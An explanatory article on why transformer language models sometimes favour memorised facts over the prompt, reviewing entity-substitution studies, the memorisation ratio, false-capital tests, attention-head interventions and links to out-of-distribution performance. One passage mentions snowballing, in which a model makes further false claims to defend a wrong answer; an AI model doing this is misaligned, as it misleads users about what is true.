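# Transformers' bias toward memorised facts and its link to poor out-of-distribution performance

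## Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

Large language models are computer programs that predict text, and almost all current ones use a neural-network design called the transformer. When answering a factual question, a transformer can draw on both information stored during training and the text in its prompt. The two usually agree. When they disagree, models sometimes repeat the stored answer even though the prompt clearly supports another. Researchers have measured this tendency since 2021, mostly by giving models passages with altered facts. It may also help explain why models perform poorly on material unlike their training data and why they tend to build on earlier mistakes, though each link needs separate evidence.

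### How a transformer produces an answer

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The model generates all its output this way, so its input includes the tokens it has already generated.

Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt can favour different predictions for the same word. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, give the example of a sentence that begins "John gave a book to". "The" is a sensible guess because "to the" is so common in English. But if Mary appeared earlier in the story, "Mary" may be the better guess, and a model can get that name only from the preceding text.

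The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections in the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set them in stages. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on billions or trillions of examples. Post-training refines the resulting "base model" with methods such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers also use reinforcement learning to produce thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

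Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, so any new information has to come from the prompt. In-context learning means picking up a fact or rule from the prompt, while in-weights learning means storing one in the weights during training.

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens them to routers. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. *Attention Satisfies* (2023) traces how a model processes the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays". Feed-forward layers add the association with basketball at the position of the player's name, and attention then carries it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

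Feed-forward layers and attention both have a part in recalling memorised facts, and attention also draws on information in the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) cites work that treats feed-forward layers as a lookup store for facts. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes some attention heads that favour an answer in the prompt and others that favour the memorised one.

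Other results are further evidence that the division of labour is only a loose tendency. Chen and colleagues took Pythia-1B, a small open model, and replaced feed-forward weights with a cruder approximation. After "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 0.499 to 0.027, while that of "Spain" rose from 0.079 to 0.300. Simplifying the weights that supposedly store facts had made this fact easier to retrieve. Augenstein (2025) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that her group could remove most neurons from the feed-forward layers it examined without changing the predictions much.

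### Two sources and three kinds of conflict

Parametric knowledge, or "memory" for short, is what a model learned in training and holds in its weights. Contextual knowledge is information in the text the model receives or has already written in the current session. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), counts user prompts, retrieved documents and dialogue history as context. The dialogue history includes the model's own answers, so any wrong answers become context for later ones.

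A knowledge conflict arises when context and memory support different answers. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) asked a model whom the US fought in the First World War and gave it a passage altered to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. The model still answered "Germany". Memory bias is the tendency to give the memorised answer in a knowledge conflict.

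Xu and colleagues call this a context-memory conflict and distinguish it from two other kinds. In an inter-context conflict, parts of the context contradict each other, as when a search returns an old article and a new one that name different prime ministers. An intra-memory conflict is within the weights. The model answers the same question differently depending on how the user words it, often because the training data were inconsistent.

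Experiments on memory bias aim to study context-memory conflict, but they do not always isolate it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, points out that a passage with one swapped name still contains details that fit the original name. In the Taiwan passage, the date, the war and the combatants all point to Germany, so a model that answers "Germany" may be drawing partly on the context. Intra-memory conflict is a different problem, because a model whose stored answer changes with the wording has no single memorised answer to be biased toward.

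### The odds of the two answers

A simple piece of arithmetic helps to separate the strength of a memory from the pull of a passage. Take the odds of the memorised answer against the contextual one:

odds with the passage = odds without the passage × weight of the passage

A weight below 1 moves the odds toward the contextual answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, write the same relation in logarithms, where the multiplication becomes an addition. The relation always holds exactly, because the weight is defined as the factor that turns the starting odds into the final odds. The equation therefore explains nothing by itself, but experimenters can use it to calculate the weight from the odds measured with and without the passage.

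In an invented example, a model without any passage gives "Germany" a probability of 90% and "Taiwan" 0.1%, so the prior odds are 900 to 1. If the altered passage divides these odds by 300, they fall to 3 to 1, and the model still answers "Germany". If a passage about an obscure battle also divides the odds by 300, but the prior odds are only 30 to 1, they become 1 to 10 and the model gives the contextual answer. Both passages change the odds by the same factor, so a different answer need not mean that the model treated the passage differently.

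In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) examined one Pythia model closely and found that context swayed its answers less for entities that were more familiar from training. They illustrate the idea with a model told that Harry hugged Voldemort, which conflicts with the long rivalry described in its training data, whereas the model has almost no training data to conflict with a statement that Susie hugged Alia.

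Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the weight should equal the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the passage if the memorised answer were true divided by its probability if the contextual answer were true. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested base models against this rule. It compared the actual shift in a model's log-odds between two options, such as two novelists, with the shift implied by the model's own probabilities for the evidence. Exact agreement would give a slope of 1. The tabulated slopes for ten models from five families run from about 0.30 to 0.48, which suggests that the models moved too little. A slope of 0.4 would turn a correct weight of 1/300 into roughly 1/10 and leave "Germany" ahead by about 90 to 1.

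Kawada and Kellis looked at the other factor, the prior odds. A Bayesian reader uses these in full, which is the same as raising them to the power of 1. On arithmetic questions where an outside source proposed an answer, the power in nine models was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their prior odds less than full weight. With a power of 0.5, prior odds of 900 to 1 count as only 30 to 1, and the passage with a weight of 1/300 now makes the odds 10 to 1 in favour of "Taiwan".

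The two findings concern different quantities and tasks, so they need not conflict, and one model could underuse both its prior and the evidence. Neither finding settles whether models rely too heavily on memorised facts. The "prior" in an arithmetic test is the set of answers the model would give unaided, including its characteristic mistakes, and a mistake in multiplication is not much like a stored fact about 1917. Measuring memory by removing the context is nonetheless common. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) uses the same comparison in a method for making models follow documents.

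### When the memorised answer should win

A model is sometimes right to follow its memory rather than the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses a football example to illustrate the case for each. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup final has Argentina stored as world champions. If the prompt contains the news that Spain beat Argentina in that final, the model should follow the prompt. But a model that readily accepts new statements can also be misled by false ones, including text that an attacker has planted in a document.

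Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflicts to outdated memory and misinformation, and warn against trusting either source blindly. The Taiwan passage is historically false, and a careful reader who found it in a book would suspect a misprint. "Germany" is the wrong answer only if the task is to report what the passage contains.

The task therefore has to specify which source the model should rely on. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the same contextual information could help or harm depending on whether the task called for the document or for stored knowledge. Jeripity Venkata tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on documents containing a false statement. The models almost always followed the document when told to answer only from it. When told to use their own knowledge, with the false statement still in the prompt, they followed the document in 6% to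 71% of cases, depending on the model. Models at the upper end of that range usually follow the document even when the user asks for stored knowledge, which is the opposite of memory bias.

### Three ways to be out of distribution

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training data. The term is vague unless we specify how the input differs, and three kinds of difference matter here.

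New topics or new answers are the mildest departure from the training data. Longpre and colleagues trained models on Natural Questions, a standard collection of questions, and tested them on NewsQA, a collection of news questions. They also set aside test questions whose answers had never appeared in training. The task was always to read a passage and answer a question.

When the rules change, the input looks familiar but the familiar response is wrong, as in a well-known riddle with one premise altered or addition in base nine. A problem may also involve only ordinary facts and rules, but have a longer input, or need a longer chain of steps to answer, than those in training.

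Memory bias can clearly cause failure when the rules change, because a memorised solution competes with the one the prompt requires. The link is less direct for new topics. A model has little stored about a subject missing from its training data, so it has less to favour over the passage, but training may still have taught it to answer without fully using what it reads. For a change in length, it is not clear in advance that any memorised answer is involved.

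### Three claims and the evidence they need

The first claim is that models favour memory over context. The weak version is that they sometimes repeat a memorised answer that contradicts the text, and the strong version is that they usually do. A fair test of either version needs a task in which the context should determine the answer, and a model that has stored the original fact. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models did not meet the second condition. They almost never gave a book's real author when the prompt named a false one, but they could not name the author without the false statement either, so they appeared to favour context only because they did not know the fact. The test also has to vary the wording, because in the same study rephrasing the question could change the rate of memorised answers by tens of percentage points. Xu and colleagues,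 surveying the work up to 2024, found no definite rule for whether models follow memory or context.

A model can show both memory bias and poor OOD performance without the first causing the second. Models do badly on unfamiliar material for many reasons. A model that does badly on news questions, for example, may have seen little news in training. The most direct test of a causal link would be to reduce the bias, hold the amount and variety of training as constant as possible, and see whether OOD scores rise. An improvement on new topics might not carry over to changed rules or greater length, so each sense of OOD needs its own test.

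The last claim is that memory bias underlies models' over-commitment to their earlier errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that simple errors can derail AI systems in projects with many steps. Researchers have also described snowballing, in which a model makes further false claims to support a wrong answer, even though it can reject those claims when asked about them separately. Both these cases and memory bias look like stubbornness, but the resemblance may be superficial.

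An experiment by Jeripity Venkata shows how the two can become entangled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a contradicting document 99.1% of the time when it saw the document alone. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the document followed with a note that a new source disagreed, the figure fell to 85.1%. Memory may have held firm, or the model may have been following its earlier answer as one more piece of context. The experiment cannot separate these, since for any fact the model had stored, the same answer now stood in both places. (The note about disagreement may have had an effect too.)

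A better test uses an earlier answer that is wrong and that the model can identify as wrong in a new context. Memorised knowledge then counts against the error, which only the text already written supports. A model biased toward memory should correct the error. If it keeps the error instead, context is outweighing memory, and a method that makes models rely more on context could fix the Taiwan case while making this one worse.

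## Swapping names in a passage

The altered passage about Taiwan comes from a test that Longpre and colleagues designed to run automatically over whole collections of questions. The method, entity substitution, replaces a name, date, number or place in a passage so that the passage supports a new answer. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) describe it in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* as the most popular way to test how question-answering systems handle conflicting knowledge.

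### From question to altered passage

Longpre and colleagues studied systems in which a search program, the retriever, finds passages and a language model, the reader, answers from them. Their main reader was T5, a pre-trained transformer that writes out its answer and can therefore give one that is not in the passage. They fine-tuned it on Natural Questions, pairing each question with a single retrieved passage. Many of these passages did not contain the answer. At test time, they bypassed the retriever and gave the reader either a passage that did contain the answer or an altered copy of that passage.

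To make the copies, they used software that labels names in text to select questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or location. They then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage. They discarded any question that the reader had got wrong with the original passage, and sorted its responses to the altered passage into three groups: the original answer, the substitute, and anything else. A match had to be exact, so "the astros" did not count as "the Houston Astros".

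They chose the replacements in four ways. The table uses their example question, "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", whose answer in the passage is Saint Peter.

| Substitution | Source of the new answer | Saint Peter becomes | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Another answer of the same type in the dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Popularity | An entity of the same type, with a chosen level of fame | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
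| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type | the United Nations | 16% | not graded |
| None | Original passage | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |

The last two columns show the results of a quality check in which the researchers themselves graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind. "Fluent" means the new name fitted the sentence grammatically. "Correct" means a person who read the altered passage and the question picked the substitute as the answer. Most of the main results use corpus substitution, where human readers picked something else 18% of the time, so even a careful reader would score well below 100%. Type swaps are deliberately nonsensical. Alias substitutions create no conflict, so they are useful for testing the effect of changing the words but not the facts.

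### The memorisation ratio

Longpre and colleagues summarise the results with the memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a reader sees 200 altered passages and gives the original answer 40 times, the substitute 100 times and something else 60 times. The ratio is 40/140, or 29%, because it excludes the 60 other answers. A second reader that gave 40 original answers, 100 substitutes and no others would have the same ratio, although it followed the passage 71% of the time and the first reader only 50%.

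*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) restates one of the main results as 17% original (memorised) answers and 47% substitutes, which gives a ratio of 27%. The ratio omits the remaining 36% of answers, more than twice the share of memorised ones.

Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these other answers from the corpus substitutions. Three were really the original answer and five the substitute, worded in a way that the exact match had missed. In seven cases the reader had copied an unrelated part of the passage. The largest group, 19 of the 40, were answers the reader had made up. For example, given a passage in which "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", it answered "the oiled bird", while the real meaning is "the crazy chicken". A made-up answer may well come partly from the weights, but it is not a memorised fact, and the ratio does not include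 it.

The ratio also depends on the assumption that the model already knew the original answer. A model that answers correctly with the original passage may have remembered the answer or simply found it in the text. Du and colleagues point out that the lowest ratios can include questions whose original answer the model never knew, a problem Fouilhé and colleagues also had with small models.

### What raised and lowered the ratio

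Longpre and colleagues trained a reader on Natural Questions that rarely gave the substitute more than half the time and returned to the original answer in up to 20% of cases. A reader trained on NewsQA returned to the original in up to 75%. Longpre and colleagues conclude that such readers are unlikely to rely on retrieved text over their memory. This seems right for the NewsQA reader, but it is too strong for the Natural Questions reader, which gave the substitute almost three times as often as the original answer (47% against 17%). That result supports only the weak version of the first claim, that models sometimes repeat a memorised answer when the text contradicts it.

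The ratio rose with model size, from under 15% for a T5 model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion, on both training questions and new questions with familiar answers. It showed no sign of levelling off. The simplest explanation is that a bigger model stores more of its fine-tuning data, so its prior odds on the memorised answer are higher. The trend may not hold for today's far larger models, because their training differs too. For example, *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that instruction tuning made models in three families more likely to reject a tersely stated false fact.

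Longpre and colleagues also trained some readers on the retriever's top passage and others on passages further down its ranking. The ratio rose as fewer of the training passages contained the answer, and it was close to zero when all of them did. A plausible explanation is that when the passage lacks the answer, training can reduce the reader's error only by storing the answer in the weights. If the passage contains the answer, the reader can do just as well by learning to copy it, which also works for other questions.

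The substitute's fame had a smaller effect. For questions about people, the researchers sorted possible substitutes into five equal groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. The reader was more likely to answer with the substitute when it was famous, and more likely to give the original answer or something else when it was obscure. This held for training questions and questions with familiar answers, but popularity predicted little when the original answer was new to the reader.

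Type swaps gave the highest ratios. When the software replaced a date or number with a name, the reader gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training. This hardly seems a fault, since a person's name cannot be the year of a battle. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this behaviour may help protect readers against planted misinformation, at least when the false statement is absurd.

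An extractive reader, which can only select text from the passage, had a negligible memorisation ratio because the original answer was no longer there to select. But on questions it had answered correctly before the swap, it still gave some other wrong answer at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on NewsQA. T5 also gave other answers at least 15% of the time after alias substitutions, even though an alias such as "Simon Peter" does not contradict the original answer. So changing a passage can disrupt a reader's answers for reasons that have little to do with memory.

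One possible safeguard is the reader model's confidence, which ought to fall when its sources conflict. If the swap had no effect, confidence would be lower on the altered passage about half the time. It was lower for 74% of training questions and 69% of NewsQA questions. A system could decline to answer when confidence drops, though this would replace wrong answers with no answer rather than correct ones.

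### Where the memorised answers came from

Longpre and colleagues kept the Natural Questions development set out of training. The ratio was 29.5% on the training questions, 27.1% on development questions whose answers appeared in training, and 1.5% on development questions whose answers did not.

All three groups come from the same collection, and the same software altered their passages, so the obvious difference between them is fine-tuning. Much of the memory this test measures consists of answers T5 had recently learned from one set of questions, rather than general knowledge from pre-training. The result is therefore narrower than a phrase like "parametric knowledge" suggests, and it is a poor guide to how strongly a model favours a fact that appeared thousands of times in its web training data.

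The comparison is imperfect. With the original passage, the reader answered only 32.9% of the unfamiliar-answer questions correctly, against 62.7% of the familiar ones, so the unfamiliar ones that passed the filter may have unusually clear passages. Pre-training also seems to contribute. The ratio on NewsQA was 9.3% even though the reader had not trained on that collection, so the original answers must have come from pre-training, answers common to both collections, or clues left in the text. For the largest T5 models, the ratio rose even on the unfamiliar answers.

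Chen, Zhang and Choi reached the same view using the same split and a different reader. With every passage altered, their ratio on Natural Questions was 4.1% for familiar answers and 0.5% for unfamiliar ones, and they attribute the effect almost entirely to fine-tuning. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites later work by Goyal and colleagues that suggests how fine-tuning could do more than add new memories. When the model has already memorised the answers to many training questions, it can answer them correctly without the passage, and training strengthens its reliance on recall.

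### Readers with a hundred passages

Chen, Zhang and Choi thought the original experiment was unrealistic because it used a single passage, while most systems of the time gave the reader many to make up for the retriever's mistakes. The researchers used Fusion-in-Decoder, a reader based on T5 that can draw on up to 100 passages while it writes an answer, and replaced every mention of the original answer in those passages. The ratio fell to 3.6% on Natural Questions and was 8.5% on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.

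They also varied the number of passages in training and at test time. These are the results for Natural Questions:

| Passages per question in training | Retrieved sets containing the answer | Ratio with one passage at test | Ratio with the training number at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 86.8% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
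| 100 | 88.7% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

The third column is the informative one. A reader trained on 100 passages hardly ever fell back on memory even when it saw a single altered passage, so the conditions of training mattered more than the amount of text at test time. This agrees with what Longpre and colleagues found when they varied the retriever. With 100 passages the answer is nearly always somewhere in the text, and a reader that copies will nearly always be right. The two studies differ less in their findings than in which kind of reader they treat as typical. (Each row uses a somewhat different set of questions, because each reader had to get the question right first, so small differences between rows mean little.)

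The ratios also stayed low when readers were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, so unfamiliar questions alone did not make them rely on memorised facts. A reader trained on 100 passages from Natural Questions had a ratio of 8.6% on TriviaQA, and one trained on TriviaQA had a ratio of 5.6% on Natural Questions.

Memory appeared to matter more when the passages disagreed. Chen, Zhang and Choi replaced the answer in a random half of the passages that contained it, so that the original and the substitute had similar support. On Natural Questions, the reader model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. They conclude that the model uses its stored knowledge to break ties.

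Their results for familiar and unfamiliar answers suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In the half-altered condition on Natural Questions, the ratio was 71% for familiar answers and still 62% for answers that had never appeared in fine-tuning. Pre-trained knowledge could account for the 62%, but so could the passages, because only the altered ones contain a name that does not belong there. Only the nine-point difference clearly suggests an effect of fine-tuning.

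A low ratio also does not mean that a reader understands the text. In another test the researchers changed the verb instead of the name, so that a passage about when the Buffalo Bills last won their division read "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East". When they negated every sentence containing the answer, the 100-passage reader still gave the original answer 71% of the time. Either memory or careless copying could cause this mistake, but copying is more likely because this reader rarely relied on memory elsewhere.

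Chen, Zhang and Choi caution that memorisation may not be rare in models with much richer stored knowledge or systems with much worse retrieval. Within those limits, their results show that heavy memory bias comes from particular training conditions, not from the transformer itself.

### The trouble with swapped text

Automatic swaps produce some strange passages. Chen, Zhang and Choi found a case where the question was whom the Lions played on Thanksgiving and the software had substituted "Heartbreak Hotel" for the answer. A passage in the original study describes "The His Airness River" as 251 kilometres long. Köksal, Aksitov and Chang (2023), in *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models*, note that a swap can change someone's date of birth without changing the date of death or the age. Shaier and colleagues, citing Eisenstein and colleagues, add that swaps can break a passage's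 grammar.

The problem remained five years later. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built 99,094 altered examples for training models to follow documents. One passage gives the actor David Soul's birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois" and later mentions the "Amritsar White Sox". Their software also does not update pronouns, so "he" may refer to a woman. All 200 examples in their quality audit passed, but the audit checked only that the swap had taken place and that the length was reasonable.

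Odd text could inflate the measured bias, because a model can reasonably discount a passage that looks unreliable and rely on memorised facts instead. The type swaps fit this account, since the most absurd substitutions produced the highest ratios. In terms of the odds, a garbled passage should get a weight closer to 1, and a model that gives it such a weight is not biased.

But the oddness of a swapped passage cannot by itself explain why a model gives the original answer. The corpus swaps were presumably about as clumsy for familiar answers as for unfamiliar ones, yet the ratio was 27.1% for familiar answers and 1.5% for unfamiliar ones. An odd passage may make a model rely less on the text, but the model still needs a stored answer to fall back on.

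Chen, Zhang and Choi tested the objection more directly by using more plausible substitutes. For 448 questions, they replaced the original answer with one that would be right under another reading of the question. If implausible names were causing the memorised answers, these swaps should have produced fewer of them. But when all passages were altered, the reader gave the original answer 5.8% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random substitutes on the same questions. More plausible names therefore did not reduce memorised answers, at least for this reader, though both rates are low and the rest of each passage still described something else.

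The objection is stronger against claims about how common memory bias is. Rates measured on swapped passages apply only to such passages, and more natural text gives different results. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) found that models rarely moved away from the position that real web evidence supported.

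### Training on altered passages

The second claim, that memory bias contributes to poor out-of-distribution performance, depends heavily on Longpre and colleagues' last experiment. For every retrieved training passage in which they could swap the answer, they made a corpus-substituted copy with the substitute as the correct response. Adding these copies made the training set 25% larger. They then measured the ratio on altered passages, as before, and accuracy on the original ones.

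| Questions | Memorisation ratio | Exact match | Change in exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% | −6.0 |
| Development, familiar answers | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% | +1.5 |
| Development, unfamiliar answers | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% | +7.1 |
| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% | +4.4 |

(Longpre and colleagues print the first change as −5.0, but their two scores differ by 6.0, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.)

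The method clearly reduced memory bias in this setting. Accuracy also rose on both sets that count as out-of-distribution here, by 7.1 and 4.4 percentage points, a relative gain of about a fifth in each case. The drop on the training questions is consistent with this, because a model that relies less on memory will get more questions wrong when it had memorised the answers.

It is less clear whether the weaker bias caused the better accuracy. The new training set was also larger, had more varied pairings of questions and answers, and had a higher proportion of passages containing the answer, since every added copy contained it. If 48.5% of the original passages contained the answer, the figure Chen, Zhang and Choi measured for single passages in a similar set-up, the additions would raise the share to about 59%. Training on passages that more often contain the answer makes a reader model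 rely more on the text, even without swapped names. Longpre and colleagues do not report a control run with the same number of ordinary extra examples, all containing the answer, which would have separated these explanations.

In *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021) tried several ways of doubling a training set of 90,000 Natural Questions examples. When they added machine-written questions about random Wikipedia passages, exact match fell on all six other datasets they tested, for instance from 80.3% to 74.3% on SQuAD, a standard reading test. More data alone was therefore not enough, at least when it was machine-written.

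Their own method did better. It searched for passages closely related to an existing question but with a different answer, and generated a new question for each. "Who is the captain of Richmond Football Club?" might lead to a question about who captained the club's women's team. This raised exact match on four of the six collections, including a gain from 35.9% to 42.9% on biomedical questions, and left it roughly unchanged on the other two. The added passages were ordinary Wikipedia text, not designed to contradict anything the model knew. The benefit may come from seeing similar questions with different answers, which, like false statements, make answering from the question alone unreliable.

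Köksal and colleagues came closest to running the missing control. They avoided clumsy swaps by having a large model, PaLM 2, write a passage and answer for each TriviaQA question. They kept the cases where the answer was wrong but the passage supported it, such as a short biography that credits Judy Blume with Shirley Conran's novels. They also built a set of about the same size from passages with correct answers. Then they trained T5 models with 3 billion weights on each set and tested them on six other datasets.

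The average score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 62.4 after training on the original human-made data, 63.6 with the generated true passages and 65.7 with the generated false ones. Generated text accounts for 1.2 points of the improvement and false content for the other 2.1. This is decent evidence that conflict with memory itself helps, but the two generated sets shared only about half of their questions. The true set contained questions that PaLM 2 could answer and the false set contained questions it had got wrong, so the sets may also have differed in difficulty.

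*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) reports a contrary result from another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on 8,300 examples, most of them minimal edits of the others that changed the correct judgement, did no better on text from new sources than models trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. The edited set had only about 70% as many distinct word sequences, which may have cancelled out any advantage. The paper also cites a similar finding for reading comprehension. The edits were meant to remove giveaway wording, not memorised facts, so the result bears only indirectly on memory bias, but it shows why such comparisons need to control for the size of the training set.

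The original figures are also puzzling because the largest gain, 7.1 points, came on questions where the ratio had been only 1.5% to begin with, so the reader had almost no tendency to repeat the right answer from memory when the passage was altered. And the accuracy test used unaltered passages, where remembering the right answer would have helped.

If memory was doing harm there, the reader must have recalled the wrong answer, such as one stored from a similar training question. Longpre and colleagues hint at this when they write that stored knowledge can coax models into poor decisions. The memorisation ratio cannot detect this because it counts only the original answer to the question being asked. A direct check would be to count how many of the reader's mistakes on the unfamiliar questions were answers from the training set, before and after the altered passages were added, but Longpre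 and colleagues do not report that count.

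## False capital cities

Altered passages usually still contain clues to the original answer. A simpler test replaces the passage with one false sentence, as in the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The only clue to Warsaw is the country's name, so a model that answers "Warsaw" must be recalling a memorised fact.

The prompt leaves open whether the user wants the true capital or the one in the text, and a person could reasonably give either. The test therefore measures which source a model relies on by default.

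### Familiar countries and famous cities

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave prompts of this kind to Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights and to four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They paired 248 countries with each other's capitals to make 62,992 prompts, and checked whether each response contained the real capital or the false one. Pythia's training text is public, so they could also count how often it mentions each country and city.

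The more often a country appeared in training, the more often the models gave its real capital. As models got larger, they began to give the real capitals of the most frequently mentioned countries before those of rarer ones. This is expected, since a fact with more mentions in training should have higher prior odds.

Models were also less likely to repeat a well-known false city, such as Beijing, than an obscure one, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, however common the country was. Longpre and colleagues had found the reverse for people, with their reader choosing famous substitutes more often than obscure ones. The difference may arise because every false city in this test is the capital of another country. A model that has often seen Beijing described as the capital of China has a second stored fact that conflicts with the prompt, but it probably has no stored fact that conflicts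 with John Wayne being at the gates of heaven.

### Adjusting a single attention head

Yu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that determine which of the two cities it names. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running total, a long list of numbers to which every attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output. At the end, the model multiplies the total by a fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token, and converts the scores to probabilities. Because the contributions add up, researchers can apply the same matrix to one head's output to see whether it directly favours "Warsaw" or "London".

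Yu and colleagues did this for all 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B. They called a head that favoured the real capital a memory head and one that favoured the false capital an in-context head (later papers call it a context head). They then chose one head of each type and multiplied its output by various factors.

Without any change, the model gave the real capital 43% of the time and the false one 26%. Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7, which reverses its effect, raised the false capital's share to 86.2% and cut the real one's to 4%. The effect of frequency also disappeared. Strengthening the same head raised the real capital's share only to 50%.

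Much of the effect of changing one of the model's 384 heads may have come from making the model reproduce the prompt's sentence, including its false ending, so the head may not be a simple switch for memory. In the unmodified model, 31% of responses contained neither city, mostly because the model repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". After the change, the number of responses that began "The capital of", followed by the country and "is", rose from 7,961 to 57,440.

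The head is also specialised, with weights that mostly promote place names and other geographical words. On CounterFact, a collection of false statements about many subjects, the same adjustment reduced both memorised and in-context answers and increased invalid ones. Yu and colleagues found a second head with a similar effect on capitals but no such clear link to geography.

### The same test on 31 models

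In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the test on 31 models, including larger Pythia models and two recent open families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral-3. The largest model had 32 billion weights. The researchers used 47,299 prompts about capitals and added five other kinds of fact.

| Kind of fact | Prompts | Average share of memorised answers | Correlation with model size |
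|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 47,299 | 30% | +0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | +0.80 |
| Author of a book | 500 | 18% | +0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 500 | 7% | +0.77 |
| Company founder | 203 | 7% | +0.81 |
| Official language | 193 | 58% | +0.43 |

The correlation is a rank correlation, which would be +1 if every larger model gave more memorised answers than every smaller one. The average share of memorised answers was 24%, with the six kinds of fact weighted equally. Models therefore sometimes give the memorised answer despite a plain statement that contradicts it, but official languages were the only kind of fact for which they usually did so.

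Larger models gave more memorised answers for every kind of fact, partly because they know more. This is consistent with Longpre and colleagues' findings for T5. When Fouilhé and colleagues removed the false statement, recall was 13% in the smallest Pythia model they tested and 53% in the largest, and it rose with size from 28% to 64% across the Qwen3 base models. Models with at least 1.4 billion weights already knew 85% or more of the capitals and official languages, and these two kinds of fact had the weakest correlations with size.

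The trend is also uneven. In the Pythia family, the share of real capitals rose from about 4% in the model with 160 million weights to about 64% in the one with 2.8 billion, then fell to about 34% at 6.9 billion and rose to 44% at 12 billion. Yu and colleagues had stopped at 2.8 billion, where the share was highest.

Results can differ much more between model families than between model sizes. Given the same prompts, the 14-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Instruct gave the real capital about 89% of the time and Qwen3-14B about 1% of the time, so an average of 30% represents neither model well.

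### Where frequency stops mattering

The newer models' training data are not public, so Fouilhé and colleagues estimated how familiar each country was from how often its name appears in a general collection of web, Wikipedia and news text. In 17 of the 31 models, the share of answers giving the real capital clearly rose with this frequency. For Pythia-12B, it rose from 11% for the tenth of countries named least often to 75% for the tenth named most often.

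Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such effect. The result for Qwen3-14B is weak evidence, because the model gave the real capital at most 2.4% of the time in any frequency group, which left hardly any room for a difference between groups. The base version of Qwen3-14B is more informative, because it gave the real capital between 21% and 32% of the time in every group, with no rise toward the more common countries.

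Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations. A model trained on vast amounts of text may store even rare facts firmly, or the general word counts may not match Qwen3's training data. The second explanation fits poorly with the results for the smaller Qwen3-Base-4B, whose share of real capitals rose from 2% to 66% across the same frequency groups. Alibaba reportedly trained every Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens, so the amount of data alone cannot explain the difference between the models either. Most likely, frequency stops mattering when a model has both enough training text to learn rare facts and enough weights to store them.

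### Opposite effects of post-training

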